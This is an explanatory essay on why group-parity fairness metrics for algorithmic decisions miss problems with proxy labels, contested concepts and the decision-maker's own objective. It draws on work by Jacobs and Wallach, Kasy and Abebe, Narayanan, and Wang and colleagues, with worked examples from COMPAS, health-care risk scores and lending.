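Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for this kind of mistake, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought to computer science. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or a teacher's effectiveness. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures it. Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence into seven kinds:

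- **Face validity:** the results look plausible.
- **Content validity:** the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Medical cost fails here because it also reflects access to care.
- **Convergent validity:** the measure agrees with established measures of the same concept.
- **Discriminant validity:** it does not pick up unrelated things.
- **Predictive validity:** it predicts related facts that did not go into it. Patients with equal predicted costs should have been equally ill, and were not.
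- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports well-founded theories about the concept.
- **Consequential validity:** using it has acceptable effects.

Agreement with other measures is reassuring only if someone has properly checked those measures. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading health algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not have exposed the problem with using cost as the target.

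Risk scores that use arrests as a proxy for crime can be wrong about how dangerous defendants are. Arrest records miss offenders whom the police never catch, as in the COMPAS data, and include innocent people. Suppose half the defendants in each of two groups, A and B, reoffend, and the police arrest 40% of the reoffenders in A, 60% of those in B, and no one else. Rearrest rates are then 20% and 30%. A score calibrated on arrests would rate B as one and a half times as dangerous on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

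Jacobs and Wallach argue that a score based on arrests "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". The evidence supports this claim better for drug and traffic offences than for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample research showing that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for the former, where police go looking for offenders. They also examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery.

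Much of that difference arose because police forces made fewer arrests per crime in areas where Black people made up a larger share of offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that communities with a history of mistreatment may cooperate less with police. Either way, a score trained on violent arrests might understate the risk from some Black offenders. The police data also omit unreported crimes, so they are not enough on their own to correct the scores.

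### Two assumptions about the records

Anyone who applies a parity metric assumes something about how records relate to reality. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) made this assumption explicit by separating three "spaces". The construct space contains people's true qualities, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what an institution records, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission to a college. They then described two worldviews.

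Under "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate. If d(p, q) is the true difference between two people and d′(p, q) is the recorded difference, then for some small ε

|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ε, for every pair of people.

Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", applicants' records accurately reflect their true qualities. A college that believes this can treat applicants fairly by giving similar decisions to those with similar records. Under "we're all equal", groups of applicants have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, so large gaps in their records come from distorted measurement, and a college that believes this should give the groups similar outcomes. Friedler and colleagues proved that each policy achieves its aim if its assumption is true. But if the groups really do differ, equal outcomes discriminate against the group with the stronger candidates.

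Neither worldview fits the health-care case. Cost records were a distorted measure of need, but need also differed between the groups. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. A hospital that assumed equal need and imposed demographic parity would have given Black patients about 12% of the automatic places, fewer than they received under the biased score. Friedler and colleagues allow for cases where distortion adds to a real difference, but handling one requires evidence about the people themselves.

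"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but hold that the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools, and should not count against them. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but test results can refute only the factual one.

### Which disputes better labels can settle

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", which treats them as measurement problems that can be solved by collecting better data and predicting the right thing. Some faults are plainly of this kind. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that measured income in a way nobody would defend. It could count £1,000 in wages paid on 30 March and another £1,000 paid on 29 April as a single month's income of £2,000, and cut the claimant's benefit.

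The health-care repair worked because the people involved agreed that the programme was for patients in poor health, and because the medical records contained evidence of health that did not depend on cost. They still had to choose between defensible labels. Black patients made up 21.0% of those selected when the label was avoidable cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) studied cases with several reasonable targets and no clear best one. Using the dataset released with the health study, they found that switching between targets can change who gets selected considerably more than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target. An institution can use its choice of target to narrow a gap between groups or to serve its own interests.

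Some labels cannot be checked against independent evidence. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines the prediction of recovery after cardiac arrest and finds that researchers can fill in these labels in several equally justifiable ways, which lead to different predictions for new patients. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which way is right.

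Better data is least help in choosing a label when people disagree about the concept the label is meant to capture. Friedler and colleagues describe three things a college might want from its admissions. It might reward what applicants have achieved so far, look for innate potential whatever their upbringing, or try to offset differences in social class. Even if the college knew everything about two applicants, one with excellent grades after years of private tutoring and one with good grades earned while working nights, it would still have to decide which had more merit. Each aim calls for a different label, and a model could satisfy equalized odds for one label and violate it for another.

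Jacobs and Wallach call such concepts "essentially contested". They distinguish disagreements about what a concept means, which are about values, from disagreements about how to measure an agreed concept, where evidence can help to settle the matter. They want people to argue about values openly, because the people a system affects may not be able to follow an argument made in formulas.

A defendant's risk of reoffending seems more contested than they suggest. ProPublica counted almost any new arrest as reoffending, including arrests for misdemeanours, while Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model that predicted only arrests for violent crime. Even with a complete and accurate record of every offence, a court would still have to decide whether being likely to shoplift is a reason to detain someone.

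People defining a prediction task can easily miss the difference between what happens and what ought to happen. Black and colleagues asked 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, to define prediction tasks in groups. In the group working on organ transplants, some members wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, and others wrote that it would predict who would receive one. A hospital's records of past transplants provide labels only for who received an organ.

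## The objective that parity metrics take as given

Suppose a lender makes its money from late fees. Its ideal customer repays in the end but keeps missing due dates, so its target variable is whether an applicant will keep paying late fees. The lender has accurate records and a model that predicts perfectly, so it approves everyone who will keep paying the fees and refuses everyone who would pay on time.

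| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would keep paying late fees (approved) | 40 | 40 |
| Would pay on time (refused) | 60 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Share of approved who keep paying late fees | 100% | 100% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups. Its target variable also measures exactly what it wants, so it does not have the hospital's problem of a poor proxy. But if the fees cost each borrower 400 more than the credit is worth to them, the loans leave 80 people worse off by a total of 32,000. Comparing A with B cannot reveal this, because both groups lose the same amount.

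Now suppose the lender does the opposite. It refuses those 80 people and lends to the 120 who would pay on time, each of whom gains 200. The approval rate is now 60% in each group, the true positive rate is 0% and the false positive rate is 100%. Each rate is again equal between the groups, so we cannot use that equality to distinguish this rule, which helps 120 people, from the first, which harms 80.

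### Merit as whatever serves the decision-maker

*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) turns this kind of case into a general argument. Most parity metrics test whether a system treats people of equal "merit" equally, whatever their group. Merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's aim, such as repayment for a bank or late fees for this lender. A system that passes serves that aim evenly across groups, but passing cannot show that the aim is justified, because the test assumes it.

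The objective can be an ordinary one, such as profit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees who will add most to its profits. Its algorithm passes over several Black employees, partly because it predicts that one would probably have children and another would probably care for elderly relatives, making them less available outside regular hours. An economist applying the usual test finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximises profit as intended.

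Demographic parity does not involve merit, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Its weakness is that it treats the decision as a benefit that groups should receive at equal rates. Suppose 40 people in A but only 20 in B would keep paying late fees. The lender could achieve demographic parity by refusing 20 of the 40 in A, sparing them the fees, or by lending to 20 more people in B. If the lender approved 40 people in B and nobody in A, an auditor who assumed that approval benefits applicants would report discrimination against A, although the lender was exploiting B. Demographic parity therefore cannot justify the lender's aim either.

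### Why maximising profit can produce parity

Kasy and Abebe also put the argument in mathematical form. Let W be 1 if the decision-maker selects a person and 0 if not, let M be the person's merit, and let c be the cost of selecting someone. The decision-maker maximises

E[W(M − c)],

where E means the average over all applicants. For an employer, M is what a worker would produce, c is the wage, and the expression is profit per applicant. The employer cannot observe M in advance, so it predicts merit from the applicant's details, x. If m(x) is the average merit of people with those details, the best rule is to select everyone for whom m(x) is above c.

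Now suppose that merit is either 0 or 1, that c lies between them, and that the employer predicts perfectly. Everyone it selects has a merit of 1, so the average merit of those selected is 1 in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity. The error rates are also equal, because they are all zero. In this model, an employer can violate predictive parity only by departing from its own aim, measuring merit badly, or predicting imperfectly. For example, a manager who turns down productive applicants out of dislike for their group sacrifices profit.

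Kasy extended the result to employers who predict almost perfectly. Suppose the two groups are the same size and half of each is productive. If the employer misjudges 1% of all applicants, Kasy's formula implies that hiring rates for equally productive members of the two groups differ by at most 8 percentage points. If the employer misjudges 5%, the limit is 40 points. Kasy concludes that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups.

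That conclusion is too strong for systems that predict badly. COMPAS misclassified about 35% of the Broward defendants, and at that error rate the formula sets no useful limit on the gap. Parity can also cost the decision-maker a great deal, as in the credit data Hardt and colleagues studied. But even an expensive constraint only limits how a lender pursues profit, and does not test whether the loans are good for borrowers.

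### Three ways that parity and equality can diverge

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of judging fairness by merit, and give an invented example of each.

Inequality can look legitimate when it is based on merit. Suppose an employer knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Of 100 applicants in each group, 80 in A and 60 in B would be productive, and hiring from a group is profitable if more than half its members are productive. The employer hires all 200 people, which violates predictive parity because 80% of those hired from A are productive, compared with 60% from B. A new test then identifies productive applicants perfectly. The employer hires only those 80 people from A and 60 from B, which satisfies predictive parity. But 60 people no longer get a job, 40 of them from B.

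Parity metrics also cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Suppose everyone in group A starts with one unit of wealth, everyone in group B starts with none, and a job adds one unit. Half of each group is productive, but a subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone in B along with the productive half of A. This violates predictive parity, although everyone ends up with at least one unit. If the government removes the subsidy, the employer hires only the productive half of each group and predictive parity holds, but a quarter of the people have nothing and the variance of wealth rises from 0.19 to 0.5.

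Equality between groups can also increase inequality within them. Suppose half of group A's workers produce 1 unit and half produce 2, while group B's workers are evenly divided among those who produce 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a wage of 0.7, the employer hires everyone who produces at least 1. Its hires from A produce 1.5 units on average and those from B produce 2. If a law requires predictive parity, the employer can comply by no longer hiring the less productive half of A. Both averages are then 2, but group A is more unequal and nobody in B has gained.

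In all three examples, the rule that satisfies predictive parity also creates fewer jobs. Kasy and Abebe count what the workers gain from a job but not what the employer gains or loses, so part of the fall in welfare comes from less hiring. The examples show that greater parity can accompany greater inequality, but not how often it does.

### Measuring an algorithm's effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe propose that auditors measure how an algorithm changes people's lives. Let Y be an outcome that matters to the person, such as income or days in jail. It would be Y₁ if the algorithm selected them and Y₀ if not. The auditor chooses a measure of inequality for the whole population, such as the variance of Y, and estimates how selecting each kind of person would affect it. For the variance, that effect is

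n(x) = average of (Y₁ − mean)² − (Y₀ − mean)² among people with details x.

The effect of replacing one algorithm with another is then approximately

(share of the population covered) × average of (change in the chance of selection × n(x)).

Suppose the average income is 50. A job would raise one applicant's income from 30 to 45, so n(x) is 25 − 400 = −375. It would raise another's from 60 to 80, so n(x) is 900 − 100 = 800. The two may be equally productive, but hiring the poorer applicant reduces inequality and hiring the richer one increases it.

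Kasy and Abebe applied their approach to the COMPAS data, with jail time as the outcome. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the other, the scores predicted reoffending perfectly. "Higher risk" means a score above 4.

| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
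|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk Black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Higher-risk white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants (days) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average jail time, white defendants (days) | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in jail time (days) | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range of jail time, all defendants (days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

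Predictive parity improves from left to right because the racial gap in the first two rows falls from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between and within racial groups rises at each step. Their figures support this for the overall spread of jail time, but the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles at the first step and then stays about the same.

The jail times are estimates that rely on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that scores were effectively random among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal record and charge. More unequal jail time is also not always worse. Perfect prediction could make jail time more unequal, but nobody who would stay out of trouble would get a high score, which many people would consider an improvement. A court could eliminate this inequality by jailing every defendant for the same number of days.

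### Working out whose interests a rule serves

An auditor can also start from the decisions and work out whose interests they favour. Suppose a rule maximises the sum of everyone's gains, each multiplied by a welfare weight, ω. The rule selects a person only if ω times their gain is greater than the cost of selecting them, so anyone it selects must have a weight above cost/gain, and anyone it refuses must have a weight below that ratio. Kasy and Abebe call the weights inferred this way inverse welfare weights, and propose them as one measure of social power.

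Suppose a place in a health programme costs 1,000, and the programme accepts patients who would gain 2,000 but refuses patients who would gain 5,000. This rule implies a weight above 0.5 on gains to the accepted patients and below 0.2 on gains to the refused patients, so a gain to an accepted patient counts at least two and a half times as much as the same gain to a refused patient.

The same method shows what the parity metrics did not measure about the late-fee lender. Suppose each loan to a late payer earns the lender 300 and costs the borrower 400, while each loan to someone who pays on time costs the lender 50 and benefits the borrower by 200. Someone who values the borrower's money at ω times the lender's would approve the first loan only if 300 − 400ω is positive, which means ω is below 0.75. They would refuse the second only if 200ω − 50 is negative, which means ω is below 0.25. The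 lender's rule is therefore best only for someone who values a borrower's money at less than a quarter of the lender's.

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) uses a related method on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. It separates the households that benefited most from those given the most weight in the programme. It also estimates what would have changed if the designers had valued health differently relative to education, or had given every household equal weight.

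The weights describe a pattern of decisions, not anyone's motives. The health programme may have refused the patients who would gain 5,000 because nobody there knew how much they would gain.

### A proposal to turn old people into food

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made the critique in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire written as an academic paper. They describe a fictional company that grinds up old people and sells them as food. Its algorithm searches for people who appear to be over 60 and have few social ties, and drones collect them.

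The supposed researchers test the algorithm on 900 photographs and find that it is biased, selecting 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but no more than 3.4% of any group of transgender or non-binary people. The company responds by adding data on 3,000 more people. The algorithm then selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The rate for those white men stays at 44.6%, but the average across the 30 groups rises from 9% to 50%. The company has come close to parity by killing far more people. It also gives its victims ten seconds to object and tells them which variables it used.

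The paper is a reductio ad absurdum of the claim that an algorithm is ethical if it is fair between groups, accountable and transparent. The company's system meets all three conditions, at least as the company understands them, but it is monstrous. The claim implies that this system is ethical, which is absurd, so meeting the conditions is not enough.

The satire does not prove that the conditions are worthless. If the company killed people of only one race, it would be discriminating as well as murdering, and an audit could detect the discrimination. The satire also does not show that real systems have bad aims. Everyone rejects the company's aim without needing an argument, whereas people disagree about high-fee lending and pretrial detention.

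A defender of accountability could also reply that ten seconds to object is sham accountability, and that old people with real power over the company would stop the killing. Parity metrics have no such defence, because even exact parity would not make the killing acceptable.

### Where optimisation hides choices

Few organisations state their aims as plainly as the fictional company. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe six places where a choice about values can go unnoticed when an organisation looks for the "best" decision:

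- Values: a clothing company that picks the cheapest textile supplier may leave out the working conditions in the supplier's factory.
- Boundaries: a transport authority may set road tolls and carpool lanes separately, although each affects the other.
- Other agents: a board with no union representatives may put dividends before pay, and a factory may ignore the people downstream who get its pollution.
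- Measurement: a health system may use cost as a measure of need.
- Approximation: an analyst may solve an easier version of the problem and still call the answer optimal.
- Justification: people may call a decision "optimal" without saying what it is optimal for. Any decision is the best answer to some problem if one chooses the objective and the available options to suit it.

Engineers usually add parity as a constraint, and Laufer and colleagues explain why constraints can protect a value only weakly. A constraint rules out some options but gives no reason to choose among the rest, and the best remaining option is often at the limit. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats may build the minimum number. A bank that is allowed a five-point gap in approval rates will tend to keep the whole gap if narrowing it costs money. The late-fee lender does not have to change anything,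 because its most profitable rule already satisfies the constraint.

A private company running a city's buses might maximise profit while providing a required minimum of service to poor neighbourhoods, whereas a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both take account of access and money, but the poor neighbourhoods may get very different service depending on which one is maximised.

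### Discrimination as one part of justice

Defenders of parity metrics can reply that nobody designed the metrics to judge a system's purpose. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, covers objections to differences between groups, while another chapter covers the reasons individuals might have to object to a decision-making scheme itself. On this view, the late-fee lender is a matter for consumer protection law, and an anti-discrimination test is not defective for missing the harm the lender causes.

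This reply is right about what the metrics are for. It also explains why parity can matter even when the aim is bad, since a lender that sought out only B's late payers would be discriminating as well as exploiting people. But it relies on someone else examining the aim. Disparate-impact law covers the aim only in part, because the employer's defence of business need depends on what the business is trying to do. In disputes over risk scores for courts and child-protection agencies, the decision to use a tool often depends on whether it is fair. If nobody examines anything else, a good result on a parity metric is treated as approval of the whole system.

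### Putting people's welfare into the calculation

Some researchers have responded by including people's welfare in the mathematics through a social welfare function, which combines measures of each person's welfare into a single number. One justification is the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. A cautious person choosing this way would avoid rules that leave some people very badly off.

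*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applied this to predictive models. It scores a model by the average of b^α, where b is the benefit each person gets and α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α means more caution. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is more equal, but four of the five are better off under the second. With α = 0.5, the first scores 0.89 and the second 1.00.

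They only partly question the objective. Under their method, the engineer still minimises prediction error, subject to a minimum welfare score, and each person's benefit depends on how the prediction compares with their true label. In their test on the COMPAS data, a correct prediction gives a benefit of 1, a wrongly unfavourable one 0 and a wrongly favourable one 1.5. With these values, every applicant to the late-fee lender would get a benefit of 1, because the lender's predictions are all correct, and the score would not reflect the harm.

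*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) compares a designer who maximises accuracy under a parity constraint with one who maximises people's welfare from behind the veil of ignorance. Suppose a clinic knows only whether each patient belongs to group A or group B, and 20% of A and 80% of B need treatment. The welfare designer treats everyone in B and nobody in A, which is the right decision for 80% of patients in each group. Equalized odds forbids this because, with no other information, the clinic can satisfy it only by treating the same share of both groups. Whatever share it treats, the proportion of right decisions averages 50% across the two groups. For example, treating everyone is right for 20% of A and 80% of B, and treating a random half of each group is right for 50% of both.

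Liang and Lu prove that, provided people differ in which decision is best for them, any pair of such designers will choose differently for some population. The designers can still agree in other cases. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, the welfare designer would treat everyone, which satisfies equalized odds. Liang and Lu conclude that parity constraints need a justification other than this kind of welfare, not that they are wrong.

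Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, assign separate payoffs to the decision-maker and the people it judges. They look for decision rules where neither the decision-maker's payoff nor fairness can improve without making the other worse (the Pareto frontier). They prove that these rules always set a threshold for each group on the predicted probability of the outcome. Sometimes the threshold is a maximum, so the rule selects the people least likely to have the outcome.

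In one of their simulations, the payoffs fit a treatment that is worth 1 to sick patients and −1 to healthy ones. The provider gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. With no fairness requirement, it treats anyone whose chance of being sick is at least one in three. To narrow the gap in average benefit between the groups, the provider does best by giving the better-off group worse care. It treats more and more people in that group, including those whom treatment is likely to harm. Once it treats everyone there, it narrows the gap further by refusing the patients most likely to be sick.

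This depends on measuring unfairness as a gap. Wilms and Heitz also allow fairness to mean the average welfare of the worst-off group, and the two measures give opposite results for the late-fee lender. Both groups lose an average of 160 per applicant, so the gap is zero and the lender's most profitable rule counts as perfectly fair. By the welfare of the worst-off group, the same rule scores −160, and refusing all the harmful loans would raise the score to 0. The welfare measure therefore gives a reason to question the lender's aim, although the lender's profit is still weighed against fairness.

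### Whether welfare weights settle the disagreement

Kasy explains that anyone who writes down a social welfare function has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much weight each person gets. Making these decisions resolves some disputes. For example, anyone who gives a late-fee borrower more than three-quarters of the lender's weight will reject the loan. People can therefore agree to reject it even if they disagree about whether a poor borrower should count the same as the lender or twice as much.

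In other cases the disagreement becomes one about weights. Suppose detention harms a defendant by 100 units and a violent crime harms its victim by 400. With equal weights, a court should detain people whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 25%. If the defendant's harm counts double, the threshold rises to 50%, and if the victim's counts double, it falls to 12.5%. Two people who disagreed about the threshold will now disagree about the weights, which more data about defendants cannot settle. But each can see what the other's position implies and check whether they apply the same weights to other decisions.

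The measure of welfare is also open to dispute. Economists usually judge a person's welfare by that person's own preferences. The late-fee borrowers chose their loans, so by that standard the loans may have benefited them, unless they misjudged the fees. To say that each borrower lost 400, an analyst has to show such a mistake or reject the borrower's choice as evidence of welfare.

Some researchers propose asking people what a prediction is worth to them. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) treats accuracy as a scarce resource and considers who should get correct predictions. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) uses an auction to find out how much people value accuracy, and trains a model to maximise the total benefit they report. But people's bids may depend on how much money they have, and an accurate prediction does not always benefit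 the person it is about. For example, a borrower who pays late fees would be better off if the lender's prediction were wrong.

Kasy and Abebe also ask who controls the data and who chooses the objective. A method that collects people's values does not remove that power. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the mulching proposal, makes this point about research that trains language models to reflect the values of different communities. Its fictional company surveys communities about whom to kill. In the three communities for which the company reports figures, the share of each group it kills is within four percentage points of the share the community wanted. When people complain about its selections, the company discards their answers as outliers and replaces them with generated ones.

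## Whether a prediction should decide the case

A defendant can object to going to jail for a crime that nobody has committed, even if the criminal court has an aim that most people share, such as preventing violence, and uses a risk score that treats every group alike.

Suppose a court has 200 defendants awaiting trial, 100 from each of two groups. In each group, 20 would commit a crime if released. The score marks 30 people in each group as high risk, including 12 of the 20, and the court jails all 60. Both groups have a detention rate of 30%, a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 22.5%, and 40% of the people jailed in each group would have committed a crime. The court satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but 36 of the people it jails would not have committed a crime if released.

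In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) uses pretrial detention to separate three complaints. The first is that the system treats some defendants worse than others, as ProPublica said of COMPAS. The second is that the state denies defendants what it owes every defendant. Detention on predicted risk locks people up to prevent a future crime, and some legal scholars argue that this fails to respect them as responsible agents who could still choose not to offend. A score that defendants cannot understand or challenge may also deprive them of procedural protections. The third complaint is about the institution. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms those left behind, and a modern risk score may delay reform of a bad detention system.

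Parity metrics address only unequal treatment. They do not address complaints about what the state owes a defendant, which would stand even if the court had only one defendant and no groups to compare. They also do not address complaints about the institution, which concern what happens to people with high scores, because a parity constraint changes only who those people are.

Narayanan does not claim that detaining people based on predicted risk is always wrong, but anyone who defends the practice must decide how much risk justifies it. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In the imagined city, the court jails 60 people to prevent 24 of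 them from committing crimes. If a jail stay were as bad as the average crime, detention would do two and a half times as much harm as it prevented.

### Why unequal treatment became the main complaint

Narayanan helped to write the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, then became disillusioned and moved on to other work. The essay explains why such a varied coalition settled on comparing groups. Engineers could set aside the organisation using a system and work on a clean mathematical problem. Lawyers found new questions under familiar discrimination law. Journalists had a story that readers understood immediately, and the long academic dispute over whether unequal error rates matter hardly affected public opinion. Civil rights groups could draw attention to old injustices, because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions.

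The approach also seemed to avoid a political fight. Advocates could present redistribution as a technical correction or as enforcement of existing law. Companies found the approach less threatening than calls for deeper reform because they could respond with technical adjustments and voluntary principles.

Narayanan judges the movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions, but concedes some successes. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police altered a risk tool that may have flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

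The essay traces the failures to three causes:

- **Broken institutions.** A gap between groups may be a symptom of a process that works badly for everyone. Employers buy hiring software partly because they have no good way to choose among applicants, and removing bias from the software does not give them one.
- **Missing procedural protections.** People need explanations and appeals, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed. These require staff, and organisations often automate to save on staff.
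- **Disagreement about values.** In 2016 journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Someone still has to decide how far a retailer must make up for centuries of segregation, and Narayanan thinks this is a matter for democratic politics.

Narayanan, an insider, bases his judgment of minimal effectiveness on his reading of well-known cases. He does not count harms or remedies, and a list of public scandals would leave out any system that a company quietly dropped for fear of causing a scandal.

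### The case against predictive optimisation

Some of the same researchers had already made a broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college uses such a system if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

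Deciding cases by prediction is attractive because the alternatives are poor. Officials often write crude rules and never test them, and human judgement is expensive and inconsistent. A model is meant to find whatever rule best predicts a stated outcome.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study. They checked each for seven flaws. The last column gives the number of flaws for which they had concrete evidence about that system.

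| System | What it predicts | Decision | Flaws with concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or failure to appear in court | Release or bail | 6 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family | 6 |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whether to interview or hire | 3 |
| EAB Navigate | Staying at college or graduating | Which students to help | 2 |
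| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether someone would judge the user at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check | 2 |
| Optum's ImpactPro | Health-care costs | Place in a care programme | 2 |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to sell life insurance, and at what price | 0 |

The seven flaws are:

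1. **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** One student may be likely to drop out because of failing grades and another because of a planned move to a different city. Tutoring helps only the first. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. **The target is a poor stand-in for the goal.** ImpactPro predicted cost when hospitals cared about illness.
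3. **The training data do not match the place of use.** One pretrial tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
4. **People's futures are hard to predict.** A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137, and so did people with little or no criminal justice expertise.
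5. **Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance.** The impossibility theorems apply, and adjusting a model does not change the conditions that produced the gap.
6. **Proper appeals use up the savings.** Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to contest decisions in any of the eight systems.
7. **People adapt to the measure.** A proposed American kidney-allocation score favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. A patient whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, which weakened the incentive to look after them. That was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

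Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least meet those claims to be legitimate. They would presume that any new system fails to do so until its developer shows otherwise, because the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a model. They list 27 questions for the developer to answer. They would demand less of a travel agency deciding who gets its advertisements than of a court, because the stakes are lower and the customer can go elsewhere.

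Wang and colleagues had concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. For the other 34, they relied on studies of similar systems or on their own analysis. They attribute the gaps to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the case is still much stronger against COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than against Velogica. In the 2024 journal version, they replaced the abstract's claim that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that the method fails on its own terms.

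The flaws also do not show that the alternatives are better. A judge who guesses which defendants will reoffend must also predict unpredictable behavior, and does so without a precise definition of what to predict. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They suggest several alternatives, including simple published categories and partial lotteries. A college could set a minimum standard and choose at random among the applicants who meet it, which would be more honest than ranking them by differences that predict little. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

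### What an abstract model leaves out

Narayanan's charge of a category error is not new. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, used the same phrase for treating fairness as a property of software. Courts and employers can be fair or unfair, they argued, but a tool is only one part of what a court or an employer does. They described five traps for researchers who study the tool alone:

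- **Framing:** leaving out the people who act on the tool's output.
- **Portability:** moving a tool, or a definition of fairness, from one setting to another where it does not fit.
- **Formalism:** treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, though the outcome is the same.
- **Ripple effects:** ignoring how the tool changes the institution. A judge who sees a risk score at sentencing may give more weight to danger and less to rehabilitation.
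- **Solutionism:** never asking whether the best remedy involves technology at all.

Kentucky's experience with risk assessment illustrates the framing trap. Narayanan cites Stevenson's finding that risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban counties did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. Within a county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

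A tool with perfect parity can produce the same pattern. Suppose judges used to release 40% of each group, and a new tool recommends releasing 70% of each. Rural judges follow it, but urban judges ignore it and keep releasing 40% of each group. If 80% of group A's defendants but only 30% of group B's appear before rural judges, the release rate becomes 64% for A and 49% for B, a gap that an auditor who examined only the recommendations would miss.

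### Changing what a high score leads to

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that the conflict between parity metrics looks so serious because researchers treat everything around the decision as fixed. He distinguishes formal equality, which judges everyone by one standard at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that disadvantage some groups.

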